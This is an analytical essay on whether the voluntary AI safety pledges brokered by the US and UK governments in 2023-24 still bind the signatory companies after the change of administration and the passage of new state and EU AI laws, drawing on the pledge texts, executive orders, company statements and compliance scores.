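# Whether government-brokered AI commitments survive a change of administration

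## What was pledged, by whom and to whom

Between July 2023 and August 2024, the American and British governments persuaded the companies that build the most capable AI systems to make a series of public promises about safety. No law required the promises or set a penalty for breaking them. Officials asked for them, the companies negotiated, and the government announced the outcome. A promise made this way is a *brokered pledge*. The government that arranges and announces it is the *broker*, and each company that makes it is a *signatory*, whether or not anyone signed a document. The Associated Press described safeguards "brokered" by President Biden's administration in a July 2023 report, which Fortune ran as *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023).

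Both governments have since left office. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024. In the United States, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. People disagree about whether the companies still owe anything under the pledges, and they often rely on different evidence. Some rely on government announcements, some on the companies' own statements, and some on the wording of the pledges. These sources can conflict, so it helps to begin with the documents.

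| Pledge | Date | Broker | Companies | Form | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, first round | 21 July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Joint text, with an announcement | Until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect |
| White House commitments, second round | September 2023 | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Joint text with a new scope, with an announcement | Same sentence |
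| White House commitments, third round | 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple | Announcement that Apple had joined | None of its own |
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | UK | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Chair's statement after a meeting | None |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korea | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu; from February 2025 also Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai | Joint text, with an announcement | No end date; safety frameworks due by the French summit of February 2025 |
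| US testing agreements | 29 August 2024 | None: the US AI Safety Institute is itself a party | Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed memoranda of understanding | None in the announcement |

### The White House commitments

The seven companies of the first round appear in the government's fact sheet, of which the policy database AGORA keeps a copy, AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The White House announced eight more that September. Ten months later, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), officials reported that Apple had "signed onto" the commitments. There are eight of them, here in the order of the September 2023 text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*:

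1. Red-team new models, which means attacking them on purpose, with staff and outside experts, to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and disloyal insiders.
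4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images, by watermark or by data about their origin, so that users can recognise them.
6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

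The government's summaries promised somewhat more than this text. In its September announcement, the White House said companies would develop ways for users to know "when content is AI-generated", but the text covers only audio and visual content. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, noted the same gap in the July round, which did not cover written disinformation. The paper also found no rule on how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model, or on when a company may publish its weights for anyone to download. A reader who knows only the announcement may therefore accuse a company of dropping a commitment it never made.

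The scope of the promises changed between the two rounds. The July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), limits commitments that mention particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. The September text replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

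The two tests are nearly the same for the company that leads the field but differ considerably for one that trails. Under the July wording, a trailing company could release a series of models, each better than its last but all weaker than GPT-4, and none would be in scope. Under the September wording, each new best model of its own counts. Nothing in either text replaces the earlier wording with the later one for the first seven companies, and the announcement about Apple does not specify which version Apple joined. The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could mean the frontier of July 2023, which would put most later flagship models in scope, or the frontier on the day of each release, which would include only models that surpass all earlier ones.

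The scope limit applies to five of the eight promises. The passages on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports refer to models or systems "within scope" or "in scope". The passages on sharing information, researching societal risks and addressing society's great problems have no such wording, so they apply to a company regardless of what it releases.

Both texts contain an identical sentence on how long the promises last, called here the *duration clause*. It states that companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same ..." "Intend" is weaker than "will", so a company could argue that it stated a plan without promising to keep the commitments for any length of time. The clause sets no end date and does not mention the White House, elections or a new president. It also does not specify who decides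 whether its condition has been met, or whether regulations covering a few of the issues end all eight promises or only the matching ones. How the clause applies now that some AI laws exist is a separate question.

In 2023 everyone involved expected regulations to follow. The July text describes the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the September announcement calls them a "bridge to government action". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told its clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time and that the commitments would supply "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. Nobody wrote down what should happen if the regulations never came.

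Nor did anyone set up a body to check on the companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. Without a monitor, there is no official record of whether a company kept its promises or when it stopped.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the testing agreements

The Bletchley testing statement, from the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, has the weakest wording in the table. The British government published it as chair in *Safety Testing* (2023). Eleven government participants, including the European Union, and ten named companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Developers accepted a responsibility to test their own systems, and governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that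 outsiders test them too, but the statement does not commit any company to hand over a model before release.

Many people nevertheless understood the meeting to have produced that promise. The UK government's press release kept close to the statement, claiming agreement that governments "have a role" in external testing. By May 2024, though, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment, and that, according to Politico, three of them had not yet done so. The companies may have given assurances at the meeting, but the published text contains none, so a charge of breach has to rest on other evidence.

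The Seoul commitments are far more definite. Britain and South Korea announced them on the first day of the next summit, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In the full text, which AGORA reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertakes to publish a safety framework: a document that sets thresholds for severe risk and explains how the company will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep a model below its threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. The text has a deadline for the frameworks and no clause on when the commitments end. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety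 Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a framework. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.)

Near the top of the Seoul text, the companies "affirm their commitment" to a list of current best practices that follows the eight White House commitments item by item, in the same order and often in the same words. Nine companies had by then joined both sets: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia became the tenth in February 2025. These ten have promised much the same eight things twice, through different brokers, and the second time without the duration clause. The Seoul version is narrower in that it limits red-teaming to "severe and novel threats" and covers only frontier models. Still, a company that considers its White House commitments finished would have to deal with the Seoul version separately.

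The American testing agreements differ in that the government is a party as well as a broker. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that its AI Safety Institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each gives the institute a framework for access to major new models before and after release. The institute evaluates the models and plans to suggest improvements. A change of administration can therefore disrupt these agreements from the government's side, which cannot happen to a promise that only the companies have to carry out.

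### Orders, promises and the people behind them

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It has force because the president heads the executive branch, and a successor can revoke it with another order. A company, by contrast, makes its own pledge. In *Moving AI governance forward* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it and other laboratories were "making a set of voluntary commitments" in a process "coordinated by the White House". South Korea's science minister similarly credited the Seoul commitments to the companies "in collaboration with" the two governments.

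Biden's AI order cannot have been the source of the White House commitments, because he issued it in October 2023, three months after the first seven companies made them. The White House described the order as building on the commitments. When Trump revoked the order, he withdrew instructions to agencies, but the companies' promises were in a separate document, and Biden was not the one who had made them. Wang and colleagues write that the commitments "were not undone" when the order was revoked. They say this in passing, without argument, and it establishes only that nobody formally cancelled the pledges, which can also end through neglect. The testing agreements are more closely connected to the order, since the founding of the government's AI Safety Institute followed it.

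A government (in American usage, an administration) is also distinct from the state it serves. It is a group of people who hold office for a time and act in the name of the state, which outlasts them. That is why a new prime minister inherits the national debt and the treaties. The British government's website labels the Bletchley statement and the Seoul press release as publications of the "Sunak Conservative government", and the American archive presents Biden's pages as material "frozen in time". These labels show who published a page but do not cancel its contents. The change log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added new names to the list on 7 February 2025, seven months after Labour took office. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. At least on that day, the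 Labour government treated a pledge it had not brokered as still open to new signatories.

The *promisee* is the person or body to whom a company owes its promise. The broker need not be the promisee, just as a friend who talks two neighbours into a bargain is owed nothing under it. The White House commitments themselves name no addressee, and the sources suggest different promisees. Officials wrote in 2024 that Biden and Harris had "received" the commitments, NIST described them as "made to the administration", and the July 2023 text refers to a duty "to do right by the public". The promisee could therefore be the Biden administration, the United States or the public. Which one it is matters because ordinarily only the promisee can grant a *release*, which frees the promisor from the promise.

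The Seoul text makes the division of roles clearer. Companies should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including, as appropriate, their "home governments", defined as the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government, although Britain and South Korea brokered the commitments. The definition applies to whichever administration is in office.

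### Lapsed, superseded or still in force

A pledge has *lapsed* if it expired, or the company withdrew or abandoned it, and nothing replaced it. It is *superseded* if a later law or pledge on the same matter has replaced it. It is *still in force* if it remains a promise by which outsiders may fairly judge the company, whether or not a court would enforce it.

An invented case shows how hard these can be to tell apart. In 2015 a transport minister persuades five ferry companies to promise to publish their safety inspections every quarter. The companies say they intend to continue until regulations cover substantially the same issues. A new government takes office in 2018, and its ministers never mention the pledge. In 2019 parliament passes a law requiring ferry operators to report accidents to a regulator once a year. That winter Northline, one of the five, publishes its last inspection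 and gives no explanation.

Northline's lawyer could say the pledge has lapsed, because the government that wanted it has gone, the company stopped honouring it years ago and nobody complained. A civil servant might say it was superseded, because the companies were waiting for legislation on ferry safety reporting and that legislation has since passed. A passenger could say the pledge is still in force and Northline is breaking it. The law concerns accidents, she still cannot read an inspection report, and the company never announced that it was withdrawing.

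All three accept the same history. The lawyer and the passenger disagree about whether a company can end a public promise by quietly ceasing to keep it. The civil servant and the passenger disagree about how closely a law must match a pledge in order to replace it. A public notice of withdrawal would help the lawyer, though the passenger might still deny that Northline was entitled to withdraw. A law that made operators publish inspections would nearly settle the matter in the civil servant's favour. The election matters little to any of their arguments, except that it explains why no minister complained. The lawyer needs that silence to count as consent, which is a weak inference.

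The answer may also vary by company. If the other four ferry operators keep publishing, their pledge is in force under any interpretation, whether or not Northline's is.

Poor performance alone does not show that a pledge has lapsed. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024 and gave eleven of them zero for protecting model weights. A zero means that they found no adequate public documentation, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as a careless one. Even if a company had neglected its weights, it would have broken the commitment, which is possible only while the commitment is in force.

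## The 2023 White House commitments after January 2025

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, eighteen months after the first seven companies made the White House commitments, and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. Three days later he signed his own. Neither the revocation nor the new order mentions the companies' pledges. A claim that the pledges ended that month therefore needs evidence that Trump's orders affected them indirectly or that the companies stopped following them because the president had changed.

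### What the January orders revoked

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document is mostly a list of the 78 items he revoked, 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. The AI order is listed between an order about COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and an order imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening section Trump gave general reasons for the revocations, including diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, but none concerned AI.

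Order 14148 also required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two bodies of presidential advisers, to review "all Federal Government actions taken pursuant to" the revoked documents and undo or amend those actions as appropriate. They had 45 days to propose more of Biden's "orders, memoranda, and proclamations" for revocation. Trump revoked a further batch in March 2025, in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Orders, memoranda and proclamations are all documents that a president issues, so they do not include promises by companies such as Nvidia or Adobe about their own conduct.

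Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is easy to mistake for the order that revoked Biden's. Its first section contains the sentence "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later section revokes anything by name. Section 5 sets out a procedure instead:

1. Trump's advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security review everything that officials did "pursuant to" Biden's AI order.
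2. Together with the heads of agencies, they identify whatever conflicts with the new policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".
3. The agency heads suspend, revise or rescind those "agency actions", or propose to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. Where this takes time, the agencies grant whatever exemptions the existing rules permit in the meantime.

Trump also gave the government's budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. All of these instructions were addressed to officials.

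### Whether the review could reach the pledges

An official acts "pursuant to" an order when the order authorises or requires the act. Fifteen of the sixteen companies made their pledges before Biden signed his order, so the administration could not have obtained those pledges pursuant to it. The July fact sheet that AGORA preserves lists an executive order among the things the administration was still working on.

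Apple's case is harder because it joined on 26 July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order, and the White House announced this alongside new government action on AI. A determined reviewer could have argued that Apple's decision resulted from the order. But the commitments Apple joined dated from 2023, and the remedy in section 5 applies only to agency actions, so the head of an agency could withdraw a guideline or suspend a rule but could not rescind Apple's statement about what it would do.

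The order can be read more broadly, since the review covers "policies" and "other actions" as well as regulations, and the White House's efforts to obtain the pledges might count as a policy. The dates still count against that reading. Even if it is right, and the reviewers had told officials to stop recruiting signatories, stop asking for progress reports and take down the web pages, this would have ended only the government's part in the arrangement. The companies had promised to test their models and protect their weights, which they can do without officials.

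If Trump's order could have cancelled the pledges, the seventh, on research into bias and other risks to society, would have been the most exposed, because the order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A company could study whether its model treats some job applicants unfairly and still comply with that wording, but it might prefer not to advertise the work. This pressure does not depend on any power to cancel a pledge and would be difficult to detect from outside.

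The OECD's catalogue of national AI policies (2026) misdescribes order 14179. It dates the order 20 January and credits it with revoking Biden's order "and all actions taken under it". Trump signed order 14179 on 23 January, after he had already revoked Biden's order in a separate document, and he left agencies to review the actions taken under Biden's order and decide on each. A reader who trusted the catalogue and assumed that the pledges were an action under Biden's order would conclude that Trump had cancelled them. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, published in the National Law Review soon after the revocation, described its full effect as still under assessment.

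The orders could not have ended the pledges through the duration clause either, since that clause requires regulations on substantially the same issues. AGORA's entry for the White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the order, number 14179, as one that "primarily applies to the government, rather than the private sector". An order that places no duties on AI developers can hardly count as regulation of the issues in their pledges. State and European Union laws are better candidates.

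### What the new administration did with the pledges

The July and September 2023 texts have moved from the White House website to a site that the National Archives maintains for Biden's White House. The Archives also preserves the websites of the Obama and first Trump administrations, and it takes over a whole site regardless of what happens to the policies described on it. The move is therefore no evidence of a decision about the pledges.

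On 17 March 2025, Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that he had revoked Biden's AI order and that the national emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity "remains in effect". Biden's order had amended Obama's 2015 order, and the law on emergencies requires the president to keep Congress informed. Congress printed the letter with the text of order 14148, under that order's title, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

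The letter doesn't mention the company pledges, but this means little because no law required Trump to report on them. His treatment of the emergency is a more useful comparison. The emergency predated Biden's AI order, which had added to it, and Trump assumed that revoking the order did not undo the emergency. The 2023 pledges also predate the order. The parallel is limited, though, because an emergency continues by force of law, while a pledge depends on the company standing by it.

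In the January orders and the March letter, the new administration did not state whether the pledges had ended or would continue. An official might have commented on them in a speech or an interview. The White House accord of September 2026 is a later text with its own terms.

The Biden administration's own promise did end when it left office. When the White House announced the commitments, it said the administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", in a passage that Wang and colleagues quote. Before Trump's inauguration, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told a reporter it was "safe to say" that he would "not honor the voluntary commitments in full". She also predicted less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Trump had made no commitments to honour, but her prediction about pressure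 is more plausible. Any company that kept a pledge mainly because officials might ask about it had less reason to do so after January 2025.

### What the companies told FedScoop

Turner Lee was speaking to FedScoop, a news outlet that covers technology in the federal government. For its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop reporters asked all sixteen signatories between the election and the inauguration whether they planned to stick to the commitments.

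Three companies replied that their position was unchanged. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, gave the clearest reply, saying it "intends to follow through on our White House voluntary commitments". Its spokesperson also welcomed working with the Trump administration, so the company evidently saw no conflict between doing that and keeping the commitments. Inflection said its commitments remained, and Nvidia's spokesperson said the company's position on the commitments had not changed.

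Another four companies replied without answering the question. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it was committed to working with Trump's administration, as it had been with Biden's, and pointed to posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump. The spokesperson did not address red-teaming or watermarks. Amazon wrote about collaborating with policymakers and putting safeguards in place, and Salesforce wrote about creating guardrails with "global stakeholders", but neither mentioned the pledges.

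IBM, the fourth, argued in its reply against "burdensome regulations", such as mandatory third-party audits. Yet under the duration clause, IBM would prolong its own pledge if it succeeded in preventing regulation.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop reported no reply from the remaining seven: Google, Meta, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Stability AI and Apple.

Only three of the sixteen companies affirmed the pledges, but none withdrew from them. The other thirteen gave no usable answer. Their silence is little evidence that they had abandoned the pledges, because companies have many reasons unrelated to safety testing to avoid a reporter's question about an incoming president. Anthropic, for example, gave no comment, but during the same transition period it had a public web page that listed the White House commitments among its promises.

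The survey also reflects a single moment. The companies replied before Trump had signed anything, when they knew only that he had vowed to repeal Biden's AI order. Scale AI's statement is good evidence that it regarded the pledge as binding in late 2024, but weaker evidence of its view in 2026.

In the survey, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, four of the largest developers among the signatories, neither confirmed the pledge nor withdrew from it. Only a newer statement from each company could establish what it now accepts, and that statement would have to address the 2023 commitments, as Scale AI's did, rather than express a general concern for safety.

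Two other people FedScoop interviewed doubted that the answers mattered much. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, described the commitments as broad and not "game-changing". Many of them covered work that the companies were likely to do anyway. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in that work, even if the pledges went away "as an explicit mechanism".

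Both may be right about the companies' behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't show whether the companies still feel bound by their pledges. A company that red-teams its models because its business customers insist on it will keep doing so under any president, with or without a pledge. The pledge matters only when the company wants to stop. The public can then accuse it of breaking its word if the pledge is still in force, but otherwise the company has merely changed its practice.

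Trivedi did expect one change, in the pressure on companies to publish what they were doing. Some had been reporting voluntarily. Google published an update on its progress in 2023, and in the autumn of 2024 Salesforce reported better red-teaming and changes that had made one of its features produce less toxic output. Such reports provide most of the information available to outsiders, but they take effort and invite criticism, so companies are likely to cut back on them once nobody in government is asking for them.

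### How well the companies had kept the pledges by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of the companies' performance. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text of the commitments. For example, they divided the promise on societal risks into four yes-or-no questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes; press reports and leaks did not count.

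Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 decisions. Two researchers scored each one separately and agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest. Much of the initial disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, which do not define what it means to "advance" privacy or how much a company must do to protect children. The researchers resolved such doubts in the companies' favour. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

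The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple, which had joined only five months before evidence collection ended, scored lowest, with 13%. The table groups the companies by their replies to FedScoop and shows each company's score.

| Reply before the inauguration | Companies and their scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the pledges stands | Nvidia 50%, Inflection 37%, Scale AI 37% | 41% |
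| Declined to comment | Anthropic 80%, Microsoft 73% | 77% |
| Answered in general terms | OpenAI 83%, Amazon 67%, IBM 53%, Salesforce 50% | 63% |
| No reply reported | Google 77%, Meta 67%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Stability AI 37%, Apple 13% | 44% |

All three companies that stood by the pledges had scored below the average, while the two that declined to comment were among the four best performers. With so few companies, this could easily be chance. Large developers also publish more documents, which raises their scores, and they may have more cautious press offices. Still, Scale AI affirmed a promise it had done little to document, and Microsoft would not discuss one it had documented fairly well, so neither a company's response nor its score should be used as a substitute for the other.

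The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the average could not have exceeded 21%, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero. The company scores as printed average 52.5% overall, slightly less than the 53.3% the paper gives for the whole group, a difference of four points out of 480.

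The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. This overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and automatically received full scores. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Some points depended on the government. All sixteen companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their testing agreements with the same institute, which was renamed CAISI in June 2025. If the government closed the consortium or let the agreements lapse, scores could fall in a later study using the same rubric even if no company had changed its position.

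The evidence stops less than three weeks before Trump took office, so the scores provide a baseline but cannot show whether the pledges survived the change of administration. The researchers published their search scripts, sources and scores, so another team could apply the same 30 indicators to documents from 2026 and compare the results. METR's December 2025 count of published safety frameworks is more recent, but it concerns the main promise of the Seoul commitments, not the eight promises made to the White House.

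A second round of scores would need careful interpretation. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, many of the high scores of 2024 had causes other than the pledge, and equally high scores in 2026 would not prove that the pledge was still influencing the companies. A sharp fall would be more informative, particularly in a practice that customers do not demand, such as bounties for reporting flaws.

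### Anthropic's list of promises

Anthropic is the only signatory whose treatment of the pledge is documented at several dates after January 2025. In November 2024 it opened a web page to track its voluntary commitments. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, counted 72 promises on the page, made over the previous sixteen months. That period began in July 2023, when Anthropic and six other companies made the White House commitments.

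An archived version of the page, dated 19 November 2024, lists eight sets of commitments by name (Anthropic, 2024). The White House commitments are fourth, after an international code of conduct and two pledges made in Seoul. Some of the text must have been written after that date, because it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work that the company launched in February 2025.

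In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that the White House commitments were gone from Anthropic's page, by then renamed the Transparency Hub, and posted its finding on X. The missing material included the promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The page still included a separate pledge against AI-generated sexual images of real people, which Biden's White House had also arranged.

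Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied under the posts that the removal "isn't a change in substance", that it had caused confusion and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

The public evidence does not establish why Anthropic's general pledge was deleted. There was reason to suspect a political motive. The deletion came about six weeks after Trump's order on "ideological bias" and removed a promise to study bias, at a time when other technology companies were taking language about diversity off their websites. A company that wanted to avoid trouble with the new administration might well have dropped the general pledge and kept the one about sexual images, which was far less likely to offend anyone. But Anthropic had recently renamed the page, and the pledge may have been lost by accident in the change. A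 company trying to erase its links with Biden would also have had reason to remove the pledge about sexual images.

Clark's reply matters more than the motive. He was a founder of the company, writing publicly and in the present tense about these particular commitments, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and issued his own. None of the statements FedScoop collected meets all of those conditions. The deletion gave the company an easy opportunity to let the pledge lapse, and Clark did not take it.

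In a version of the page updated on 28 August 2025, Anthropic again listed the White House commitments as item 04 of eight. It had restored the list at some point in the previous six months and, seven months into Trump's term, was presenting the pledge as one of its current commitments.

It is less clear whether Anthropic still listed the 2023 pledge in 2026. The page, last updated on 23 July 2026, still has a section headed "List of Voluntary Commitments", but its entries are collapsed, and readers cannot tell from the visible text whether the pledge is among them. The "Related Commitments" lines, which link each practice on the page to particular pledges, do not mention the White House commitments. Those lines also omitted them in the archived version, even though the list at the bottom included them, so their absence does not show that the list has changed. August 2025 is therefore the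 latest date at which the listing is certain.

Anthropic kept some Biden-era material on its July 2026 page, which still cites the pledge on sexual images as a White House commitment. The page also mentions the Pledge to America's Youth, a newer initiative from the Trump White House, under which the company is paying for AI and cybersecurity lessons for schoolchildren. It does not suggest that either pledge cancels the other.

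The page also lists most of the practices that the company promised in 2023. Anthropic says it has employees and outside experts attack its models, shares information about risks with other developers and with the British and American institutes, pays people who find flaws, and publishes a report with each new family of models. It also reports research on discriminatory outputs, the subject that seemed to have disappeared in March 2025. No outside body has verified this account for the pledge, and Anthropic might continue these practices without the pledge.

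Small changes of wording could mislead a close reader again. The section headed "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" in the archived version is now headed "Cybersecurity Safeguards". The third White House commitment includes protection against insider threats, so a critic might conclude that Anthropic had dropped it, but an editor might equally have shortened the heading. Anthropic now keeps archived copies of the page for each half-year since the start of 2025, which makes it easier to establish when something changed but doesn't explain the reason.

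In the archived version of the page, Anthropic described its safety work mostly as voluntary promises. By July 2026 it also described a second safety document, its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. It kept its older safety policy, which it described as voluntary. Anthropic now has a legal duty as well as a promise for some of its practices.

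## Whether later laws have ended the White House commitments

Under the duration clause of the 2023 pledges, the companies intended to keep their commitments only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Legislatures have passed AI laws since then. California, for example, now requires a compliance framework, which is why Anthropic wrote one. A signatory could argue that such laws ended its commitments. This argument is stronger than any based on Trump's January 2025 orders, but it works only if four phrases in the clause are read in certain ways.

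### The four phrases

The word "intend" may only state a plan, in which case a company that was sincere at the start but changed its plan in 2025 could stop without waiting for any law. It may also be a cautious promise, telling the public how long it could rely on the companies. Two law firms immediately took the broader view, and both left out the word "intend". Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT) told clients in 2023 that the commitments "will remain in effect" until regulations arrive, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* describes them as lasting until regulations "are enacted". DWT also warned that a company that broke the commitments might face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has treated broken public promises as deceptive.

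The narrow reading has a drawback for a company that wants to leave. If the clause only states an intention, a new law removes a reason to continue the commitments but cannot end them by itself, so the company still has to decide to stop.

To American lawyers, "regulations" are rules that an agency issues under a statute. In that sense, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 are not regulations, because both are statutes. The White House text gives this reading some support, because the sentence before the clause mentions "existing laws and regulations" as if they were two things. New York may soon have regulations in the strict sense, because its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The EU AI Act is a regulation by name, but in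 EU usage that means a law that applies directly in every member country.

The broad reading, under which any binding rule counts, is more convincing. Under the narrow reading, even if Congress passed a thorough AI safety statute, the pledges would continue until an agency wrote rules under it. Nobody in 2023 seems to have wanted that. The same White House document calls for "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement" without ranking them.

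The companies' clause contains no test of strictness, so a weak law could end a strong pledge as long as both covered "substantially the same issues". Lawmakers who let one set of rules substitute for another usually compare the requirements themselves. The text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) allows developers to follow a federal standard on incident reporting if its requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois applies a similar test to incident reporting, the mitigation of catastrophic risk and independent audits.

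On a broad reading of how closely the issues must match, a law on the safety of advanced AI is enough, while a narrow reading requires the law to cover the particular subjects in the pledges, such as insider threats, bias and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that rates job applicants unfairly falls well outside that definition, yet the companies promised to red-team for discrimination as well as for biological weapons. The narrow reading fits better because the companies listed eight subjects in detail and then referred back to them.

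The last phrase, "come into force", determines when a later law would end the commitments. Morrison Foerster's "enacted" would put that moment at the signature, and Davis Wright Tremaine's "implemented" would put it at some later point when the rules are working. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed a set of amendments. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than a year after the first signing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

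A law can take effect before companies have to comply with it. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have another year before they must publish a safety framework or submit to an audit. The clause could be read broadly, so that the pledge ends on the formal date, or narrowly, so that it ends only when companies have to comply. The narrow reading suits the clause's purpose, because otherwise the pledge would end a year before the duty began. On that reading, neither the New York nor the Illinois law had ended any of the commitments by December 2026.

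### Eight commitments and five laws

The table lists each commitment with the closest legal duties and the month each duty starts. "Covered" means a law deals with substantially the same issue for the companies it applies to, even if it requires less than the pledge did. SB 942, California's law on disclosing AI-generated content, is in the same part of the state's Business and Professions Code as SB 53, so their section numbers look alike.

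| Commitment | EU AI Act | State laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Art. 55(1)(a): adversarial testing of the most capable models (August 2025) | SB 53 § 22757.12(a)(2), (5): publish and follow an approach to assessing catastrophic risk, including the use of third parties (January 2026); New York § 1421 (January 2027); Illinois framework (January 2028) | Partly covered |
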